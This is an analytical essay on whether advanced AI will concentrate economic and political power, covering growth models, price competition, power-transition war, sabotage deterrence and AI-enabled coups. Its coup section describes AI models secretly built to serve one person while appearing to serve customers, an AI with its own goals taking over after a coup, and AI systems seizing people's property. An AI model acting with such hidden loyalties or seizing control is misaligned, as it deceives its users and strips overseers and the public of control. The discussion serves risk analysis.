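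People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause an upheaval long before AI was capable of taking it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies made rich by automation would use their money to weaken the opposition. But this assumes that the companies would usually win, and there are already signs of resistance to data centres, without which an economy of machines can't grow. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

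Local opposition might only move the data centres to another state or country. A serious conflict could make things worse, for example if a government automated its police because it no longer trusted officers to act against protesters. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it leaves open whether people would do better in a more turbulent one.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

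In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that AI will end up running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people accept this because they think it is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good, and that he despises it. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of the lecture that gives his personal views, Ball also warns that governments will probably make AI policy amid one emergency after another. That would leave them little time for slow changes like AI's growing role in running companies and governments.

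Ball argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment than there is, had they known what AI can do today. This is good evidence against the fastest versions of the scenario, but weaker evidence about its later stages, because most companies still need people to work alongside their AI. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and that society might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

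*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that a car drives more safely than a person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said something similar about "life-critical" decisions, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

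Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, but often favours letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some automation if it threatened too many jobs, or if AI was building its own successors without enough supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Axios stood by its report. All three companies sell AI that takes over work from people, and each would benefit from seeming more trustworthy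 than the others, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear enough for any single decision, but in the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues, people hand over control one task at a time. A city council might let AI set the hospital's budget, then plan the police patrols, then draft the council's own proposals, each time because the AI did the job better. The council would still vote on everything, but its members would understand less and less of what they were approving. Anthropic says it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. That would help if the council tried to overrule the AI, but its members might no longer understand enough to know when they should.

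## The view that competition and copying will keep power spread out

All four views so far assume that whoever gets ahead in AI keeps enough of the gains to stay ahead. People who expect power to stay spread out doubt this, because most of the benefit of earlier technologies went to those who used or copied them.

### What innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured only about 2% of what their innovations were worth to American society between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on an investment, such as the extra money a company earns by having a cheaper method than its competitors. These profits rose only slightly when productivity rose, so most of the benefit must have reached customers through lower prices.

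Nordhaus put the innovator's share at about 7% at first, and judged that it then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. Suppose an innovation is worth B a year to society indefinitely, and we discount future gains at a rate d. The total value to society is B/d and the innovator's part is 0.07B/(d + 0.2), so the innovator captures

0.07 × d/(d + 0.2)

of the total. With d at 9%, this is 2.2%. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, also made estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a minuscule fraction.

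Graylin (2026) writes in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that many investors in AI expect the first company to build AGI to capture roughly the value of the world's white-collar work, about $30 trillion a year. At Nordhaus's rate, developers would keep about $600 billion of that, which is less than Walmart's yearly sales. Graylin, a technology executive and investor, thinks most of the gains will go to the companies that use AI and eventually to their customers. In a study he co-wrote of 51 business projects that used AI, the median productivity gain was 71% where the AI asked a person for help only when it needed it, and 30% where a person had to approve its work. The companies using the AI, rather than its developers, kept these gains, though the study covered only successful projects.

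Even 2% could concentrate power if it all went to one company, since $600 billion a year in extra profit would make that company by far the most profitable in the world. Also, much of what customers gain isn't money. If a billion people each get $100 worth of convenience a year from a chatbot and its developer makes $2 from each, the users receive 98% of the benefit. But the developer has $2 billion more to invest, while the users may have no more money than before. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore a better guide to who benefits from a technology than to who gains power from it.

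### Rival sellers and falling prices

Competition between sellers is the main reason customers gain so much, and AI prices have fallen very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

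Suppose a law firm would pay up to $10 to have AI check a contract, and the computing costs the developer $1. A developer with no rivals could charge almost $10. If two developers offer equally good models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, which pushes the price down to nearly $1. If the cost then falls 13-fold, to about 8 cents, competition pushes the price down to about that level too. The law firm now gains about $9.92 on each contract, while the developers still make almost no profit and would have to check 13 times as many contracts to keep their revenue from falling.

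The timing of the price falls fits this account. Costs fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Martindale (2026) points out in *The price of AI is crashing* that customers also have less reason to commit to one supplier when prices fall this quickly. They may soon not need a supplier at all. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models people can run on their own computers were at most about a year behind the best ones.

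The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year because of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so part of the fall is a subsidy that could end. Another reader expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly than the cost of answering test questions, because people still have to check the results and AI often needs several attempts. But even a fivefold fall each year greatly benefits customers.

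Falling prices don't necessarily hurt the leader, though. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading developers' models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year when the price of the previous year's abilities fell sharply, as customers bought far more AI and paid for newer models.

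A developer with a large lead could also keep its best model to itself and use it for more than speeding up its own research. It might use the model to design drugs, patent them and charge whatever patients would pay. Everyone else could buy last year's models for almost nothing, and price figures would look excellent for customers because they cover only the models on sale. This strategy works much less well if a second developer has an equally good model, because the rival could win the customers and might patent the same drugs first.

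### Income for whatever stays scarce

When one thing becomes very cheap, people often spend more on whatever they need alongside it. Suppose a health service has $200 million a year and spends half on reading scans and half on nursing. AI then makes reading a scan 100 times cheaper, and the service reads ten times as many scans.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading one scan | $100 | $1 |
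| Scans read | 1 million | 10 million |
| Spending on reading scans | $100 million | $10 million |
| Spending on nursing | $100 million | $190 million |
| Share of budget spent on reading scans | 50% | 5% |

The share of the budget spent on reading scans would grow only if the service ordered more than 100 times as many scans. If every health service did the same and the number of nurses didn't grow, nurses' pay would rise by 90% for the same work. The AI company might have hoped to take over a $100 million business, but it would get at most $10 million.

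Graylin connects this to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services to become more expensive when machines can't speed them up. A string quartet that took four musicians 40 minutes to play in 1800 takes just as many musicians and minutes today, but their pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would find other jobs. Graylin expects people who lose their jobs to AI to move into work such as nursing and childcare. That would hold down nurses' pay but spread the income from that work among more people.

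This keeps income spread out only if many people can supply whatever is scarce. Almost everyone can offer some kind of labour, but if shortages of land, electricity or ASML's chipmaking machines limited growth instead, the extra income would go to the few who own them.

Full automation would mean labour was no longer scarce. Once robots could nurse as well as people, no hospital would pay a nurse more than a robot cost. Albrecht notes that firms would stop hiring people if robots were even 1% cheaper. The health service's $190 million would then go to whoever owned the robots.

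The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. In his view no task is safe, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing a job and train a model on the recordings. This seems plausible for jobs like packing boxes or reading scans, where it is quickly clear whether the work is good, but less so for running a company, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right. Even a few tasks like that could earn people a lot of money if the rest of the economy depended on them, but only those able to do the tasks would get that income.

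### Slow organisations

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI could do a job tomorrow, employers might take decades to let it. By "normal" they mean that AI will be like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly.

They distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and expect each to have its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. A person or business must decide to use the product, and its use spreads through the economy as organisations and laws adapt. Factory owners in the late nineteenth century gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Large gains came decades later,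 after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors. A hospital could similarly install a diagnostic AI in an afternoon, then spend years retraining its staff and settling who is liable for mistakes.

Slow adoption would make a short lead in AI much less valuable. If hospitals take ten years to change how they work, a developer that is six months ahead has the better product for only a twentieth of that time, and its rivals can sell to most of the same hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. But they also expect AI to bring the kind of inequality that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies.

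In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, even a very clever AI would need permission to test a drug on patients. They wrote that their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was a little more cautious. In a conference talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, which he thought self-improving AI might cause. He still doubted that anything a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

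His later work treats the outcome as partly a matter of choice. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that too much research aims to replace workers and too little aims to make them more capable. If researchers shifted that balance, people would remain a scarce complement to AI for longer. Companies may still prefer tools that replace employees, since such a tool can save an employee's entire wage.

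The evidence on speed is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test in which six models, including the two that led its overall ranking, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, which suggests that high benchmark scores still overstate how ready AI is to take over a job. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Individuals can start using a chatbot without redesigning anything, so this is weaker evidence about how fast hospitals and factories will change.

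Slow organisations might also matter less if AI could run new ones. Instead of persuading an old manufacturer to reorganise, a developer could build an automated factory and undercut it. The developer would still need permits and customers, but it could skip the years of retraining. Governments can also speed up adoption. According to Graylin, China's "AI Plus" plan aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

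Slow diffusion could widen the gaps between companies. In the study Graylin helped write, some organisations changed in weeks and others took years, though they used the same technology for the same purposes. If using AI well makes a company grow faster, the companies that change quickly will outgrow the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that a developer could take over the economy within months than against the idea that power could concentrate more slowly among the companies and countries that use AI best.

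### Turnover at the top

The largest companies and fortunes rarely stay at the top for long. Only 52 of the companies on Fortune magazine's 1955 list of the 500 largest American companies were still on the list in 2019. Mergers account for many of the departures, so the figure exaggerates how often large companies fail. Fewer than a tenth of the people on Forbes magazine's 1982 list of the 400 richest Americans were on the list 30 years later. Many had died by then and left their money to several heirs.

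Even a company that is right about a technology can lose its lead. Graylin gives the example of Cisco, which made equipment for the internet and became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, worth about $555 billion. Its shares then lost at least 86% of their value in two years and did not return to their peak until December 2025. The internet grew as much as Cisco's investors had hoped, but other companies made most of the money.

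The ranking of AI developers is changing as well. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third relative to OpenAI's each year.

But the largest companies and the richest people can take a growing share of the total even while the members of each group change. At its peak, Cisco was worth about 1.6% of annual world output at the time, and Apple was worth about 3.9% in October 2026. The economists Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 0.1% of American corporations held 47% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88% in the 2010s, though many companies rose and fell in between. The 400 richest Americans owned a little under 1% of the country's household wealth in 1982 and nearly 4% in 2025, though most of the people in the group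 had changed.

Turnover still makes it harder for any one person or company to gain lasting control. But it does little for everyone else if each new leader is more powerful than the last, and a more powerful leader can do more to prevent the next change. Facebook, for example, bought two companies that might have grown into serious rivals: the photo-sharing app Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, and the messaging service WhatsApp, for which it agreed to pay $19 billion two years later.

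## The view that force and politics will decide before growth does

An actor can outgrow the rest only if nobody takes away what it has in the meantime. Davidson set this problem aside when he asked whether one country could outgrow the world, and Kokotajlo's claim about small countries assumed that nobody would attack or blockade them. People who hold the sixth view think that a fast shift in shares would provoke confiscation, a coup or war.

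Suppose a leader has a 1% chance each year of losing everything this way. If it grows 5% a year and its rival grows 3%, it needs about 120 years to gain a tenfold lead and has a 30% chance of lasting that long. If they grow 100% and 50% a year, it needs eight years and has a 92% chance. Faster growth therefore makes the leader safer unless it also makes an attack more likely. The yearly risk would have to rise from 1% to 14% to reduce the faster-growing leader's chance to 30%.

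### Why property law might not last

Trammell and Patel's argument about the richest owners depends on courts enforcing those owners' claims for generations. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd that AI could become so capable while people still controlled it under the property laws of 2025. He thought it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI. If they did keep control and machines could supply everyone with everything, he expected ideas about property to change a lot. Such a change happened on a small scale when American courts gave up the rule that landowners own all the air above their land, because aeroplanes needed to cross it.

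In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but pointed to its assumptions that people will remain the main owners of capital, stay able to manage it, and have their claims respected indefinitely, even claims to whole galaxies. He saw little reason to expect this even on Earth. He noted that Trammell and Patel's own remedy, a heavy tax on capital, is a mild way of not respecting property.

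Rich owners who can't defend themselves have often lost everything. In 1307 King Philip IV of France, who owed money to the Knights Templar, ordered the arrest of every Templar in his kingdom. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might similarly take people's property while respecting one another's.

Guive Assadi argued in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that AI systems with property rights would be less likely to steal from people, because theft would make all property less secure, including their own savings. This gives AI systems some reason for restraint, but Philip IV of France also owned a great deal of property and still seized the Templars' wealth.

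Trammell and Patel have not answered the objection directly. They wrote that they were only exploring what follows from Piketty's model once machines replace labour, and their case for permanent inequality depends partly on AI making the world more stable. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell said only that he hoped no populist proposal would expropriate one particular company everyone had heard of.

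Trammell and Patel do discuss force in their essay, however. They say that a ruling elite with an obedient robot army could put down a revolution without popular support. They also suggest that people no longer needed for production might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say in how the country was run. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in a comment that biological weapons, Trammell and Patel's main example of such damage, threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. A state that feared its citizens would also have a reason to want fewer of them, or to control them more tightly.

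A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that inequality undermines property rights, because people with no stake in the existing order stop supporting it. That would limit how far the richest could get ahead of everyone else, but only while police officers and soldiers were people who might change sides. Once robots did those jobs, whoever commanded the robots would decide how secure property was.

### Why a fast shift in power can make war rational

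Political scientists have studied a similar problem between countries. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that major wars are most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state, an idea that became known as power transition theory. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that uneven growth leaves the dominant state with privileges that no longer match its strength, and that a major war has usually settled the mismatch. The dominant state may start that war itself while it is still ahead.

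But war destroys things that both sides want, so it isn't obvious why they wouldn't agree on a new division instead. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but it can't credibly promise not to use its greater strength to demand better ones later.

Suppose an established power and a rising power divide benefits worth 100 in each of two decades. Either can start a war, which takes 10 from each side and gives the winner all the benefits from then on. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources, and the established power starts with 80%.

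If the established power attacks now, it can expect 80% of 200, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting, which is 150. To prevent the attack, the rising power can give up the whole 100 in the first decade, but in the second decade it will accept no less than it could get by fighting.

| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the rising and established powers | 5% and 3% | 100% and 50% |
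| Established power's chance of winning after ten years | 77% | 18% |
| What the rising power could expect from fighting then | 13 | 72 |
| Most the established power can get by waiting | 187 | 128 |
| What the established power can expect from attacking now | 150 | 150 |

The established power should wait if the shift is slow and attack if it is fast. In the fast case, both powers would do better with a peaceful division of 160 to 40 than with a war now, from which the rising power can expect only 30. But the division would require the rising power to hand over 60 in the second decade, when it could get 72 for itself by fighting. The established power can foresee this, so it doesn't believe the rising power's promise to hand over the 60.

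The losses from a war matter as much as the speed of the shift. If each side would lose more than 30, the established power would not attack even if it expected to be completely helpless in the second decade. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that. Powell's argument is therefore a weak reason to expect all-out war between nuclear powers, but a much better reason to expect attacks that slow a rival down with smaller losses.

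### The historical record

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). Among pairs of leading powers since the 1860s, they found war in five of the ten cases where one was overtaking the other and in none of the remaining ten. Graham Allison later counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The First World War fits Powell's reasoning fairly well, because German generals expected the Russian army to become too strong for them by about 1917, and some preferred to fight sooner.

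These samples are tiny, and critics say the results depend on which cases one counts. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino concluded in *Lost in Transition* (2009) that power transitions have been rare and have more often resulted from major wars than caused them.

The cases also developed over decades, so they are weak evidence about a shift that takes a few years. Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer comparison, because a single successful test can transform a country's position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s.

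The United States attacked neither the Soviet Union nor China. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Iraq and Syria were much weaker than either the Soviet Union or China and could do less in return. A small country that tried to outgrow the world would therefore have more to fear from a preventive strike than the United States or China would.

### Deterrence by sabotage

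Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage against any country that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Rivals would have reason to stop the project because they would be at the country's mercy if it succeeded and kept control of its AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres.

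*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country holds back because it expects an attempt at dominance to fail. The paper presents this as roughly the situation AI powers are already in, and recommends ways to make it more stable, such as building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

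Countries have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons research and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But these attacks did not remove the underlying knowledge, so a determined government could rebuild.

Sabotage would have to be far more destructive to hold back a fast-growing economy than a slow-growing one. If a leader grows at 5% a year and its rival at 3%, the rival can cancel the difference by destroying about 2% of the leader's productive capacity every year. If they grow at 100% and 50%, the rival has to destroy a quarter of it every year, and an attack of that size would be hard to distinguish from war. Saboteurs would do much better to stop the AI project before the factories began to multiply, but they would have to recognise the project in time.

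Much of the criticism concerns whether countries could sabotage one another's AI projects effectively. According to Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI lacks the clear red lines and the visibility that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like any other from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that countries would struggle to track one another's progress as closely as the theory requires. A better algorithm, for example, might not require any new buildings that rivals could see.

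The difficulty of seeing a rival's progress is a serious problem for this view. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a country can usually deter a rival's military build-up if it can see it, and that preventive wars tend to happen when it can't. They cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A government that couldn't see inside a rival's data centres might likewise attack over a breakthrough that hadn't happened, or notice a real one too late.

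Critics also doubt that the threats would be believable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* agrees that countries will have reasons to sabotage each other's AI but argues that the proposed arrangement is unlikely to be stable. A president might well approve a cyberattack but hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over racing but warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Governments would then have only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

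Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, governments will want to sabotage rivals' AI projects whatever anyone recommends, so they should channel that urge into a more stable form of deterrence. This reply is convincing about motives but does less to show that deterrence would work, because a government desperate to stop a project may still not know where it is or how close it is to success.

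The American and Chinese governments have discussed some of these dangers. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on the risks of AI. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded the agreement in their accounts of the meeting, but it was only a statement of principle.

Regular contact could prevent some wars. If a Chinese data centre failed without warning, Chinese officials could ask whether the United States was responsible before they retaliated. But the 2024 agreement did not settle what either side would regard as a bid for dominance, or how each could check what the other was building. Human control of nuclear weapons wouldn't solve Powell's problem either, since in his argument human leaders start the war deliberately.

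### Seizing a state instead of outgrowing it

A small group might gain power much faster by taking over a government than by growing. Suppose a company's revenue is 0.06% of world output. The American federal government spends about 6%, a hundred times as much. The company's revenue would have to double between six and seven times to match that, and the company would still have to obey laws that a group controlling the government could change.

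Coups have been rare in established democracies because they need the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems did the work of these soldiers and officials and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

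A head of state might obtain such loyalty openly. For example, an army that feared falling behind a rival might rush to buy robots designed to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. The head of an AI company might secretly have its models built to serve him while they appeared to serve their customers, including the armed forces. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who tried to stop them.

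All of this requires AI far beyond today's, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Leaders have some reason to agree to such rules in advance, because none can be sure who would otherwise seize power.

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, which is a judgement about something that has never happened. Even if all of that risk fell within eight years of very fast growth, it would be only about 1.3% a year, far less than the 14% in the earlier example. Coups alone would therefore probably not stop most leaders from compounding.

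A coup could also remove the main obstacle to the United States outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson expected American companies and voters to resist any attempt to stop American technology from spreading abroad. A ruler who no longer depended on either could ban foreign sales and use AI to enforce the ban.

Other countries might not give the ruler time to benefit from this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence could disarm every other military power without bloodshed, unless others restrained it quickly. If it could, whoever led a coup in the leading country might soon control the world. If the project couldn't disarm them, rivals with nuclear weapons would have the motive and the means to resist.

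Wealthy backers of such a group would have little protection. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* argued that the head of an AI company might much prefer ruling everything to being a trillionaire, and would need to buy off far fewer people than there are property owners. Those who helped could also lose their share, because AI could eventually replace them.

The ruler might not stay in charge for long either. A commenter on *AI enabled coups*, an online discussion of the Forethought report, pointed out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and few people would be left to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it would have an army after the coup and could use it to pursue them.

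## How fast could an automated economy grow, and would size speed it up?

The six views disagree partly because they assume different growth rates. If output doubled every year, a difference in saving that takes generations to matter at today's growth rates could open a large gap within one presidential term. But however fast the economy grows, if two actors behave alike, the larger one gains share only if its size makes it grow faster.

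### Three kinds of growth

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed economists' models of what happens when machines replace human labour. The starting point is an economy like today's, whose output is

Y = F(AK, BL)

where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. Because machines still need workers, output per person grows in the long run only as fast as B, which has risen by about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. A large country and a small one with the same technology both grow at that rate.

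Full automation would remove the need for workers. In the simplest case, output is then

Y = AK

If the owners reinvest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the growth rate is

(dK/dt)/K = sA − δ

Suppose machines produce their own value in new machines every year (A = 1), the owner reinvests 80% of output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. The stock then grows at a continuously compounded rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the stock (K), so an owner with four factories grows as fast as one with four million. Two owners who both reinvest 80% therefore keep the same shares forever. An owner who reinvested only 50% would grow at 40%, and after four years the ratio of an 80% reinvestor's stock to theirs would have risen by a factor of 3.3.

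If A also rises, growth speeds up. When machines do the research as well, technology improves at roughly the rate

(dA/dt)/A = c × K^λ / A^β

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from putting more machines to work on research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines also do all the production, growth becomes hyperbolic however hard ideas are to find. More machines find more ideas, and better ideas produce more machines.

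Even this doesn't necessarily favour the largest actor, because these models describe one economy with one level of technology. If two countries can both use every improvement as soon as anyone makes it, A is the same for both, and they still grow equally fast if they save at the same rate. Size speeds up growth only for an actor that keeps its improvements to itself or gets improvements before others do.

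### How quickly machines could copy themselves

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how quickly robots and factories could double in number with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct them. One method compares the value factories produce in a year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to make factories two to four times as productive, which cuts their estimate to a year or less.

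Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI could do the work of the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

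These are rough figures, and at one point Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at "a few years" instead. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was high.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar answer with much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aircraft makers need aluminium, for example, and smelters need electricity and ore. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a system can expand together. In its simplest form, the calculation looks for the largest g that satisfies

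x = Mx + gSx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output, Mx is what the industries together use up, including replacements for worn-out machines, and Sx is the stock of equipment and buildings they need. The remaining output goes into expanding that stock.

Binder found that output would double roughly every year if robots replaced workers and all output were reinvested. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the result. Even allowing for construction time, output would double in well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

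The two estimates are not fully independent, since both use data from the same American agency on how much capital industry uses. They also describe an economy that already has its robots. Binder expects the machines that make robots to be scarce at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived and another two to double again, and total output would also take several years to double. So a presidential term could pass before yearly doubling began. The company that had nine months to outgrow the world would also struggle to find enough electricity.

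### Wear, energy and materials

Forethought's manufacturing calculation leaves out depreciation. Its figures imply that A is 2.6/5.4, or about 0.48. The table uses this value in the growth equation, assuming that owners reinvest everything.

| Machines that wear out each year | Doubling time at 2022 productivity | Doubling time if AI doubled productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 9 months |
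| 10% | 22 months | 10 months |
| 30% | 46 months | 13 months |

The top left figure is less than two years because new machines begin producing before the stock has doubled. The bottom row uses Albrecht's figure for AI hardware, but most factories and power stations last much longer. Depreciation alone therefore wouldn't prevent very fast growth. Growth depends more on whether AI could double what existing factories produce.

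Binder calculates that minerals would not seriously limit growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without much effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If people chose to replace fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, output would double about every two years at today's production costs.

Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources as a fixed quantity W, which earns about 5% of income:

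Y = A × K^0.95 × W^0.05

If A improves at a constant rate, this economy's growth rate settles at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times that rate. In today's economy, where capital's exponent is about a third and labour takes the place of land, the multiple is only 1.5. The technological progress that now gives 2% growth per person would therefore give about 27% growth, and output would double about every two and a half years. If machines did the research too, growth would still be hyperbolic.

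The formula assumes that resources always earn 5% of income, however scarce they become. Studies suggest that firms can replace little of the energy they use in the short term, but much more over longer periods. An economy that doubled every year would give firms very little time to adjust, so an energy shortage would slow its growth more than it would slow an economy that doubled every 20 years. Sunlight sets a much more distant limit. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a billion times as many humanoid robots as manufacturers have built so far.

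### Learning from production

Size could speed up growth if robot makers learned to build robots more cheaply as they built more of them. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double in various industries before costs halve. The estimates are one to ten doublings for chemicals, about three for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before robots cost half as much and their growth rate doubles.

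Suppose country A has twice as many automated factories as country B, and every three doublings in the number of factories halve the cost of building one. A's stock of factories initially grows at a rate that would double it in one year. If each country learns only from its own factories, B has higher costs, and its initial growth rate would double its stock in about 15 months.

| Year | A's factories | B's factories | Ratio | A's share |
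|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 3 | 69 | 11 | 6.3 | 86% |

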